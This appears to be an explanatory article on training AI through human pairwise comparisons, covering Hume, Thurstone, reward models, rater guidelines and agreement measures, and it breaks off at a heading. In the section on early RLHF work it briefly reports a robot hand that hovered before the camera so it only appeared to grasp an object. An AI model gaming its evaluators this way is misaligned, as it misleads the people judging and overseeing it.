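# Teaching AI systems a shared standard of quality through human pairwise comparisons

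## What it means to teach quality by comparison

Teaching by comparison means training an AI system on human judgements of the form "this output is better than that one". Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but cannot define. For example, most readers can say which of two summaries of an article they prefer. If asked for a rule that would score every possible summary correctly, they will offer only parts of one, such as "it should be accurate", "it should be short" or "it should keep what matters". A training algorithm needs something it can compute, and nobody knows how to turn "what matters" into a formula.

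Teaching quality by comparison starts with paying people, called raters, to judge AI outputs. The system produces two outputs for the same prompt (the request or question it receives), and a rater picks the better one. This is called a pairwise comparison. The developer stores the prompt, both outputs and the choice as one record, and a collection of these records is called preference data.

Next the developer trains a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts the network until the output the rater chose tends to get the higher score. This usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the chance that one output is preferred to the other. If this works, the network also gives sensible scores to outputs that no rater has seen, so the developer can score millions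 of outputs without the time and expense of human rating.

The last step is to train the policy, which is the AI model the developer wants to improve, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the preference data without a separate reward model, but the raters' job is the same.

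Any definition of quality in this process comes from the people who made the comparisons and is stored in the numerical settings of a network, without anyone writing it down. The method therefore depends on two assumptions that are much older than computers: that many people's judgements can add up to a standard, and that something with no physical unit can be measured.

### Two older roots

In 1757 the Scottish philosopher David Hume defended a version of the first assumption in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He granted that beauty belongs to the feeling of the person who looks or reads, not to the object, but denied that this makes all tastes equal. He thought ranking the minor poet Ogilby level with Milton was as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife. His standard of taste was the "joint verdict" of certain critics, "wherever they are to be found", rather than a formula for good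 writing. These critics have good sense and a delicate taste, are practised, have experience in comparing works, and are free of prejudice.

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show how a judge can be right before anyone can explain why. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the barrel is emptied, people find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume thought that general rules of art could prove critics right, as the key did the tasters, and *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* treats those rules as a second standard in the essay, alongside the joint verdict. A developer using comparisons has no such rules precise enough to train on and relies on the verdict alone.

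Hume saw two difficulties with this, and both apply to reward models. The first is how to tell true critics from pretenders. Hume called the question embarrassing, but answered that it is at least a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. A reward model's raters need not be like Hume's critics, since the developer decides whether to hire experts or a crowd. The second difficulty is that some differences of taste are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between them, but a reward model still has to give each text one number.

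The second assumption got its mathematics from Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out how to place things like handwriting samples, school compositions and children's drawings on a numerical scale of excellence, using only judgements of which of two is better. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same observer, looking at the same two samples on different days, will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. Thurstone supposed that each sample produces an impression of excellence that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. The distance between the typical values of samples 1 and 2 is then

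$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much each impression fluctuates, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The term $x_{12}$ is the observed proportion of judgements in favour of sample 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. If all impressions fluctuate equally and independently, the equation simplifies to $S_1 - S_2 = 1.414\,x_{12}$, with the size of the fluctuation as the unit. If judges then prefer sample 1 in 76% of comparisons, it lies about one unit above sample 2. At 92% the gap is about two units, and at 50% it is zero.

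Inconsistent judgments make the measurement possible. If every judge preferred sample 1 every time, the data would show that it is better but give no finite estimate of how much better. Thurstone later called the unit of his scale "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, and considered the law's main feature to be that it doesn't depend on physical measurement.

The equation needs more assumptions when the judgements come from a group. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group as one observer whose judgements fluctuate, so long as the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the samples. Raters of AI outputs may well be split in this way.

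Mabel Barrett had people compare handwriting samples in pairs for *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons* more than a decade before Thurstone supplied the theory. As *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* points out, a complete set of comparisons among 20 items takes 190 judgements, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of items. A thousand summaries would need 499,500 judgements. A reward model avoids most of this work because it scores an output from its content, even if no judge has seen that output.

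### Why raters choose instead of giving marks

Raters use a five-point scale differently, so one person may give a three to an answer that another would give a four. This is the problem with asking for marks, even though it seems simpler than asking for comparisons.

A study of Chinese painting shows how differently specialists can use the same rating scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 specialists, five for each of three categories of painting. Each panel judged 50 works twice, first by scoring them from 1 to 5 and then, after two days' rest, by comparing them in pairs. Although the specialists could consult throughout a set of reference paintings illustrating the score levels, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Some of that spread may reflect the pictures, since the three panels judged different ones. But one specialist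 gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%, which is harder to explain that way. If a developer averages scores like these, items that happen to go to a strict rater end up with lower scores. In a comparison, the same rater judges both items, so the strictness cancels out.

The specialists' rankings also agreed more when they came from choices than when they came from scores. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores. That gap somewhat overstates the advantage of choosing, because the specialists made about twelve times as many pairwise judgements as scores and knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. For a fairer test, Zhao and colleagues used each specialist's scores to work out which painting in each pair that specialist considered better. All five specialists agreed on 28.7% of pairs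 when the preferences came from scores, and on 42.4% when they chose directly. Some of the remaining difference may come from the coarse scale, since two paintings with the same score count as a tie. Choosing still seems to produce more agreement, though the advantage is smaller than the raw figures suggest and comparing took 108 of the roughly 115 hours of work.

A rater's own scale can also drift. Thurstone noticed that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in a piece of handwriting. In a pair, the judge sees more merit in both samples, so the difference between them remains. He also described an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes the other look worse than it would alone, though he expected this to be slight for things as complicated as handwriting.

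Evidence from language tasks supports the same conclusion, but there is less of it. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports that raters mark errors more consistently across two translations of the same text when they see the translations side by side. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), Minni, Zhang and colleagues asked eight people to judge image captions. When choosing between two captions, any two people agreed 90% of the time on average, but when they scored captions, their scores correlated at only about 0.65. These are different measures, each based on ten questions, and many of the pairs were easy. Choosing was not clearly faster, at about 9.5 seconds a question against 10.2 for scoring.

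### What a choice leaves out

A pairwise choice records which output won, but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models and three prompts. Model B wins on two prompts because its wording is a little nicer, and model A wins on the third because it avoids a critical medical error. Almost anyone would prefer model A, even though model B has more wins.

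They also prove that no algorithm given only people's choices is guaranteed to select the model they most prefer. Two developers might make the same choice on every prompt and still disagree about which prompts matter most. Their preference data would be identical, so an algorithm would have to select the same model for both, even though they might prefer different ones.

Thurstone's method infers how far apart two outputs are in quality from how often people choose each one. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will reject dangerous medical advice, so the two proportions are the same. Proportions measure how easily people can tell two outputs apart, not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that most preference data has only one judgement per pair, which gives no proportion.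 The first objection holds, but the second seems weaker because a reward model can pool many similar pairs.

Their own remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs, using imaginary money, and reported that it added 6–10% to the time per pair. In one pair where the replacement was valued highly, the question was about common data structures in computing, and the rejected answer was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?".

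Choices also don't show how good either answer is in absolute terms. A win over a terrible answer looks the same in the data as a win over an excellent one, so Zhao and colleagues kept some of their specialists' scores to tie the ranking to a meaningful scale.

A bare choice also doesn't include the reason for it. One rater may prefer a summary because it is accurate and another because it is brief, but their choices are recorded identically. Asking raters to explain their choices helps less than one might hope. Hume observed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but when critics discuss particular cases, it turns out they meant different things by those words. A reward model has to infer from thousands of choices what the raters were responding to, and it can learn the wrong feature.

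### From a backflip to ChatGPT

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Others had already learned reward functions from human comparisons in much simpler settings, and the researchers did not present the basic idea as new. They scaled it up by using neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and by applying it to far more complicated tasks.

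Their best-known example is a backflip. The robot, called Hopper, is a single jointed leg in a physics simulator. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare. The reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained on the reward model's scores, and the person compared new clips as the policy improved. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. For this task, the researchers made the comparisons themselves.

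OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also includes a reward formula that the team wrote by hand for the same backflip, as an alternative to comparisons. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum of the robot's height, the motion of its joints and its backward slide. The team spent two hours writing it and said the resulting flip was a lot less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

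A backflip has no official score, so the researchers also tested the system on tasks that do have one, which they hid from it. In these tests, most raters were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of them, but it often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning, and on Qbert it never got past the first level.

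Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. They also tested whether comparisons train the reward model better without human error, using a program that answered from the true score. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

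Two of their failures later became familiar. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, a policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the person watching to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

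Researchers next applied the method to language. In 2020 OpenAI researchers used it on summaries of text, and in 2022 the company used it to build InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. ChatGPT appeared later that year. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, summarise what each user wanted, and rate and critique sets of ChatGPT's replies.

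## How a rater is trained and makes a comparison

Developers rarely publish the instructions they give raters. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, names OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT as one of the first exceptions, though they disappeared from public view until Lambert recovered a copy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives an unusually detailed account of the whole process, based on the OpenAI summary project its authors ran.

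They wanted a model that could summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). They used only posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would affect the judgements less.

An earlier project had tried the same thing and ended with summaries that its raters thought were good but its researchers thought were fairly poor. The raters had preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original. To avoid this, Stiennon and colleagues stayed in close contact with their raters. They also collected comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches.

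### Deciding what a good summary is

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the cases where people disagreed, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. The discussions seem to have helped, since the researchers agreed with each other far more often on comparisons they had discussed.

In the instructions, they described a good summary as a shorter text that conveys the same information as the post and tries to accomplish the same purpose. They listed six criteria, with the more important ones generally nearer the top:

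1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read and expresses its ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it serves the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: its style matches that of the post.

A rater using this list may find one summary slightly better on essence and the other much clearer. The researchers gave no formula for weighing the two, and told raters that this was something to "pick up through practice and feedback".

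The researchers also changed the standard when raters moved from Reddit posts to news articles. They asked raters to care less about whether sentences flowed, because the human-written summaries of the articles had started as bullet points. They also asked for less attention to whether a summary matched the article's intent, which had been important for the Reddit posts.

### Training and supervision

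Stiennon and colleagues found raters through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and two companies that supply such workers. In paid training, new raters all judged the same set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned which summary the researchers had chosen, and why, immediately after making their own choice. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

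Supervision continued after training. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater by video call. Most comparisons went to only one rater, which produced more data for the same labour but gave no way to check the answer. The researchers therefore drew about 10–20% of each rater's questions from a pool that other raters also answered, so they could see who often disagreed with the rest and show raters those cases. They also occasionally did the task themselves to measure how often each rater agreed with them, and they fired the lowest performers.

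### A single comparison

Before seeing the post, a rater read the summaries and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. Stiennon and colleagues called these notes "naive interpretations" and found that the notes exposed ambiguities a rater might miss after reading the post.

One of the posts they print shows how this can happen. A 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date. He says he had a girlfriend for three years but they never actually dated. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", and someone who reads only that will probably think he has just come out of a long relationship. Someone who reads the post first knows what he means and may not notice the problem. This is a serious fault because the researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can't read the original.

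The rater then read the post, compared the two summaries, and used a 9-point scale to show how confident they were that one was better. A rater can be very confident that one summary is better even if it is only slightly better, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake.

The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary won, and used the confidence values mainly for checking. Because raters use the confidence scale differently, the researchers set a separate threshold for each rater, above which they expected the rater to agree with them 80% of the time. They counted only comparisons above these thresholds when testing which reward model was best. They still trained on the less confident choices, because leaving those out made the reward model less accurate.

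### Checking for drift

Raters' standards can change over a long project as people get used to the task and new raters join. To guard against this, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches comparisons between a summary by the post's author and one from a model they had trained only to imitate human-written summaries. They tracked how often raters preferred the model's summary. A change in that rate over time would have suggested that the raters' criteria were changing, but it stayed roughly constant.

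This check takes little work, and it would detect a general shift in favour of one kind of summary. But it could miss changes that cancel out. If raters became stricter about accuracy and more relaxed about clarity, the model's summaries might still win as many comparisons as before.

### Where the shared definition comes from

The researchers defined the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired raters.

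The raters still supplied part of the definition of quality, because no instructions can specify in advance what the essence of a particular post is or whether a particular phrase is confusing. The instructions supplied the criteria and their order, and feedback and dismissal pushed the remaining decisions towards the researchers' own. A rater who valued brevity more than the researchers did would learn during training that the researchers had chosen differently, and might not pass if they kept choosing the shorter summary.

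An agreement threshold removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones who have a different idea of a good summary, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between them. Hume's critics qualified through practice, delicacy and freedom from prejudice, whereas these raters qualified partly by agreeing with their employer. That seems reasonable when the developer has a definite aim and the raters would otherwise reward copied sentences, but it is harder to defend when people disagree about the aim itself. There is also some evidence that stricter selection doesn't always help, even for summaries. Leaving out the comparisons of raters who agreed less often did not improve the reward model. But those raters had already passed the training, so this result doesn't show that the training threshold was unnecessary.

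Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) selected raters differently in *PrivacyAlign*, a study of AI agents that send messages on a user's behalf and may reveal private information in them. They argue that human judgement partly defines what counts as a privacy violation, so there is no finished standard to train raters towards. They recruited 599 raters through Prolific, a site that finds people for studies. Each rater read guidelines and did one practice example before judging six pairs. The researchers removed raters who gave vague explanations or rushed, but not those who disagreed with them. This leaves more room for the raters' own views, but with so little training, some differences between raters may come from misunderstanding the task.

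### The same two answers under two sets of instructions

Nvidia has published comparisons of answers to general questions, along with the guidelines its raters followed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, told raters to consider, in order, whether an answer follows the prompt's instructions, whether it is correct, how well it is formatted, and how clear it is. Stiennon and colleagues instead put clarity before accuracy.

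Suppose the prompt is a request to summarise the post about the first date in one sentence. The man wrote that he and his date would cycle to the beach, which takes 30 minutes. There are two answers:

- Answer A: "Tomorrow I'm cycling to the beach for my first ever date, an hour's ride, and I'd like tips on what to bring and do."
- Answer B: "First ever date tomorrow, beach, 30 minutes cycling, what to bring, do what, no swimming, tips?"

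Answer A is easy to read but gets the length of the ride wrong, while Answer B is accurate but jumbled. A rater following Stiennon and colleagues' list would find that both convey the essence. The rater would probably choose A, because it is much clearer, clarity is higher on the list than accuracy, and the mistake is trivial.

Under Nvidia's guidelines, the same rater would choose B. Both answers do what the prompt asks, so the rater would decide by correctness, without considering clarity. Wang and colleagues also told raters to mark an answer as "much better" when it is correct and the other is not. Read literally, this means the rater should prefer B by the largest possible margin.

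Neither verdict is a mistake. If two developers each collected thousands of comparisons, one set following the first verdict and the other following the second, a reward model trained on the first set would penalize small errors in a readable summary less than one trained on the second. Both developers could accurately say that their models had learned human preferences.

### Ties and strength of preference

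Nvidia's raters could mark either answer as slightly better, better or much better, but they could not rate the two as equal. They could reject both answers if neither was worth choosing. The guidelines give the example of a question about what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One answer is 8 pm and the other is 10 pm, but both are wrong because it is early the next morning in Singapore.

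Wang and colleagues ruled out ties because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences. Some evidence suggests this worked. The raters had also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, their combined verdict still favoured one answer.

Ties occur even when each rater has to pick one answer. Three to five raters judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three verdicts that were closest together. For 22% of pairs the average rounded to zero, for example when two raters found the first answer slightly better and one found the second slightly better. The researchers left these pairs out of training, along with the 10% of pairs where even the three closest verdicts were far apart. Some raters wrote in their explanations that the two answers were equally good.

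A rater who cannot call a tie also needs a way to break it. Wang and colleagues told raters to choose the shorter answer when two were otherwise equal. Over many close pairs, this can teach the reward model to score shorter answers higher. Habit may also influence close choices. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, with most of the gap among the "slightly better" verdicts. The second answers may have come from stronger models more often, or people may favour what they read last.

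There is no agreed format for comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues let raters say they had no preference. According to Lambert, the public comparison site Chatbot Arena has used a tie option, while Anthropic used an 8-point scale without one for its early Claude models. Other products collect simpler feedback, such as a thumbs up or down on a single answer, or a choice of one image from several.

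Whatever scale raters use, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces each comparison to a winner and a loser before training. This may waste useful information about how strongly raters preferred the winner. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that way, it scored 91.5 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. The result rose to 92.7 when they gave a "much better" verdict three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. But requiring a larger gap between the model's scores for the two answers when the preference was stronger gave no overall improvement. Collecting the strength of preferences also takes more effort, since raters have to agree on what "much better" means as well as on which answer wins.

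### Written reasons

Nvidia's raters explained every choice in their own words, usually in about four sentences. Wang and colleagues expected that these explanations might teach a model more than the choices alone, so they trained one model to write out a comparison before naming the winner. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. They suggest that a model can learn why one answer is better more effectively by working it out itself than by imitating people's explanations. The experiment used fewer than 7,000 pairs and gave raters little guidance on how to write their explanations, so more structured ones might work better.

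Tamber and colleagues had more success with a different use. They gave an AI judge the raters' verdicts and explanations for two answers to a prompt, then asked it to assess other answers to the same prompt, which made its judgements more reliable. Here, the explanations show what the raters cared about in that situation, such as which detail about a colleague they thought too private to share.

Reasons also let a developer check what raters are paying attention to. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations and found that 77.5% discussed helpfulness and 61.4% correctness, while only 5.9% mentioned things like friendliness or humour. They took this as a sign that their guidelines had kept raters focused on substance. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people don't always know why they prefer something. A rater charmed by a friendly answer may sincerely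 write that it was more helpful.

### One overall verdict or several

A rater who gives an overall verdict decides how to weigh the criteria. Asking about each criterion separately shows where an answer is good or bad, but then somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

Stiennon and colleagues trained on overall verdicts and used separate scores to evaluate the finished models. For these scores, raters marked each summary from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The separate scales allowed stricter rules. A summary that contained anything the post didn't mention, however small, could get no more than 5 for accuracy, though it could still win an overall comparison.

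Wang and colleagues trained a model on separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Even with the best weights they found for RewardBench, it scored 92.4 on that benchmark, slightly below the 93.0 of a model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone. The four extra ratings gave more detail about each answer but didn't make the model better at picking the winner.

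Tamber and colleagues asked raters to mark whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something relevant, and then to say which message they preferred overall. Raters saw the situation, the user's request and the two messages, but not the long record of emails and documents that the agent had consulted, so they could usually tell that a message had left something out only because the other message included it. If both left out the same fact, a rater would have had little chance of noticing.

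To help raters catch things they had overlooked, the researchers showed them an AI-written list of what each message contained, without any opinion on privacy or relevance. Raters saw the list only after submitting their own verdict and explanation, and could then revise both. The order matters here, as it does with naive interpretations, because raters who saw the list first might have judged it instead of the messages.

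### Which outputs to pair

A rater can only compare the outputs they are shown, so the developer's selection limits what a model can learn from the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for selecting summaries and chose whatever seemed best at the time. They trained their first reward model on 5,404 comparisons between a human-written summary and a model's, and 5,386 between two summaries from the same model. Later they added summaries from newer models, including summaries that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several attempts.

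Two outputs that differ greatly in quality are easy to compare, but such pairs mostly teach the reward model to recognise obvious faults. Two outputs from the same model are often close in quality, and people disagree about them more. Developers still need some of these hard pairs, because a policy in training produces many similar outputs and the reward model has to rank them. They also need fresh outputs as the policy improves. Christiano and colleagues found this when they trained a Pong player using only comparisons collected at the start.

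Tamber and colleagues used three AI models to write the messages and to choose which pairs human raters would see. A pair went to the raters only if all three models judged both messages sensible, all three agreed that at least one message leaked sensitive information, and most agreed on which message was better. This saves raters from comparing pairs with no privacy problem. But it also means raters rarely see subtle leaks that the models miss, or close cases on which the models disagree, where human judgement may add the most.

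### OpenAI's reviewers in 2026

OpenAI's current work with contractors resembles the 2020 project, but the task is different. In one of the guides Cox saw, OpenAI defines an excellent response as one that understands what the user wants, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Here too, the rater has to fill in part of the definition, since people will disagree about how much warmth is appropriate when someone asks about a tax form or a divorce.

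Contractors read a prompt, sometimes with a summary of what the user has asked about before, and write down what they think the user wants. They then rate and critique the replies. Writing this down first resembles a naive interpretation because raters must commit to a reading before judging, but they interpret the request rather than the output.

In the last step, the contractor rates a set of replies instead of choosing between two. This yields more judgements from each conversation the contractor reads, and it can show that all the replies are poor. But it also brings back the problem that some raters are stricter than others. Turning each rater's ratings into comparisons can avoid this, as Zhao and colleagues did with their specialists' scores. However, Wang and colleagues tried converting ratings in early experiments and found the results disappointing for training reward models.

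Some of OpenAI's rules are much more specific than its general definition. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on Cox's reporting, describes reviewers checking for flattery, condescension, emojis and too much "AI-speak". ChatGPT may say it found information, but it must not claim to be a chef or to know what an experience is like. Reviewers flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, even though it is part of the definition of an excellent response. Unless someone else checks the facts, a pleasant reply with a subtle error could get a high rating.

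One reviewer said that the rules keep changing and often conflict. In this case the developer changes the standard and the raters follow, which is different from the drift that Stiennon and colleagues watched for. Ratings from before and after a change reflect different ideas of a good reply, and a model trained on all of them learns a mixture of those ideas. The developer can avoid this by throwing out the older ratings, which is expensive but not unusual. Lambert says that in a typical contract for human data, worth about $500,000, the buyer is still narrowing down its goals and methods during the first batches, and much of that early work ends up discarded.

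## How often raters agree

When two raters choose different outputs from the same pair, a reward model trained on both choices gets contradictory examples. Developers therefore track the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters pick the same output. Published rates range from 56% for choosing the more persuasive of two arguments to 90% for image captions. The 90% figure comes from a study by Minni and colleagues in which many of the pairs were easy.

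The agreement rate also helps in judging a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Two of the raters whose choices went into its training agreed 72.6% of the time on average. Reward models trained on such choices predicted them 72.4% of the time, which is a better result than it may seem because a second person would have done only about as well.

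### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who choose by coin toss will agree on half of all pairs on average, and chance agreement is higher when both favor the same side. If each rater clicks the left-hand output 80% of the time without reading anything, they will both click left on 64% of pairs and right on 4%, so they will agree on 68%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

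Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each side. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for agreement below it.

If two raters agree on 72 of 100 pairs and each picks the left-hand output half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. If each picks it 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125. Raters tend to favour one side only slightly, as Nvidia's did, so chance agreement is usually near 50% and kappa is close to twice the agreement rate, minus one.

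Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from assigning the same answers at random. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if each judges only some of the pairs. On a rating scale, small differences between ratings can also count as less disagreement than large ones.

### The early figures

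In OpenAI's first summary project, in 2019, raters favoured copied sentences. They chose the best of four summaries, so guessing would give 25% agreement. For Reddit posts, two raters chose the same summary 46% of the time, two researchers 61%, and a rater and a researcher only 38%. Corrected for chance, these figures are about 0.28, 0.48 and 0.17.

The 38% figure suggests that the raters shared a standard of their own, because they matched each other more often than they matched the researchers. If the raters had simply been careless, they should have matched the more careful researchers more often than each other. The researchers judged only a sample of 100 comparisons, though, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

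Agreement was higher in the 2020 project, where Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their raters closely. Two raters comparing the same pair of summaries chose the same one 72% of the time, a kappa of about 0.44. On the comparisons that researchers had judged most often, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so raters predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher did.

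Agreement varied widely around these averages. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest, which were between a human summary and one from a model without that training. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%.

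InstructGPT's raters had a much broader job, judging answers to requests for stories, lists of ideas, rewrites and explanations, but they still agreed 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, whose choices they did not use for training. These raters agreed more often, at 77.3%, although they had not taken the screening test that the first group passed. The test measured sensitivity to the preferences of different groups of people and skill at spotting harmful outputs, which don't necessarily make raters agree more.

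### Persuasion and emotional conversation

More recent studies have found much lower agreement on some tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people which of two AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Each person judged ten pairs from a pool of 50. Two people who judged the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time. Alpha was only 0.118 because they disagreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% or so expected by chance.

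Part of the reason may be that the arguments were so alike, since one model wrote them all on the same side of the same question. But Stiennon and colleagues' hardest pairs also came from a single model, and raters still agreed about 65% of the time. Those raters had training and written criteria, while people judging persuasiveness rely mainly on their own reactions, and the same argument may affect readers differently.

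Agreement is similar for emotional conversations. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), people talked to an AI model about subjects such as money, friends and politics, then said which replies they preferred. Three other people read seven of the conversations and predicted those preferences. On average, two readers made the same prediction for 57.6% of the pairs of replies. Kappa was 0.21 and 0.23 for two of the three pairs of readers and −0.02 for the third.

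The same three people agreed 74.6% of the time when they answered specific yes-or-no questions about how the person wanted the model to behave. That percentage overstates the improvement over choosing between replies, because raters agree more often by chance when most of the answers to a question are the same. One pair of raters agreed 76.4% of the time with a kappa of 0.44, which implies that they would have agreed about 58% of the time by chance. Even so, kappa on these questions ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, well above the figures for choosing between replies.

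The study also shows that agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. One of the three predicted people's preferences half the time, no better than chance, while the best was right 72% of the time. These two still agreed on 61% of pairs. They seem to have shared some ideas about what makes a good reply that the people in the conversations did not. These figures are imprecise because the study covered only seven conversations.

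### What raises agreement

Better instructions can help raters agree, at least on factual questions. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had three experts judge whether each answer an AI model gave about an image was correct. All three agreed 61% of the time at first, and 75% of the time after several pilot rounds and a revision of the instructions.

Unanimity among three people is a stricter test than agreement between two. When three people answer yes or no and are not unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs still agrees. A unanimity rate of 75% therefore means a two-person agreement rate of 0.75 + 0.25/3, or about 83%, up from 74%. When the experts compared two answers, a looser measure that Yasunaga and colleagues call non-disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

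The main change was to tell the experts to look for major errors and major omissions. A caption that said only "this is a photo of a person" now counted as inadequate, even though it contained no mistake. Some experts had marked answers down over details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. They were also told to ignore such details.

Some of this gain comes from asking people to judge less. Two experts may still disagree about the liquid, but their disagreement no longer appears in the data. That's sensible if the detail doesn't matter, but it means a higher agreement rate can reflect a narrower question rather than more similar opinions.

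The researchers' 95% agreement after discussion is similarly ambiguous. One researcher may have pointed out an error that another had missed, which would have improved the judgement, or one may have given way on a matter of taste. Either way, once they had discussed a comparison they were no longer judging it independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Raters sometimes agree more when they don't have to compare. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) wanted raters to judge whether an AI model's next line in a dialogue was reasonable. In pilot studies, raters had trouble choosing the more reasonable of two reasonable lines. The researchers concluded that forcing a choice added noise and lowered agreement, so they switched to a yes-or-no question. This limits the case for comparisons over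 marks. Comparisons work well for qualities that come in degrees, such as elegance, but these raters treated reasonableness as something a line either has or lacks.

### How far people agree with themselves

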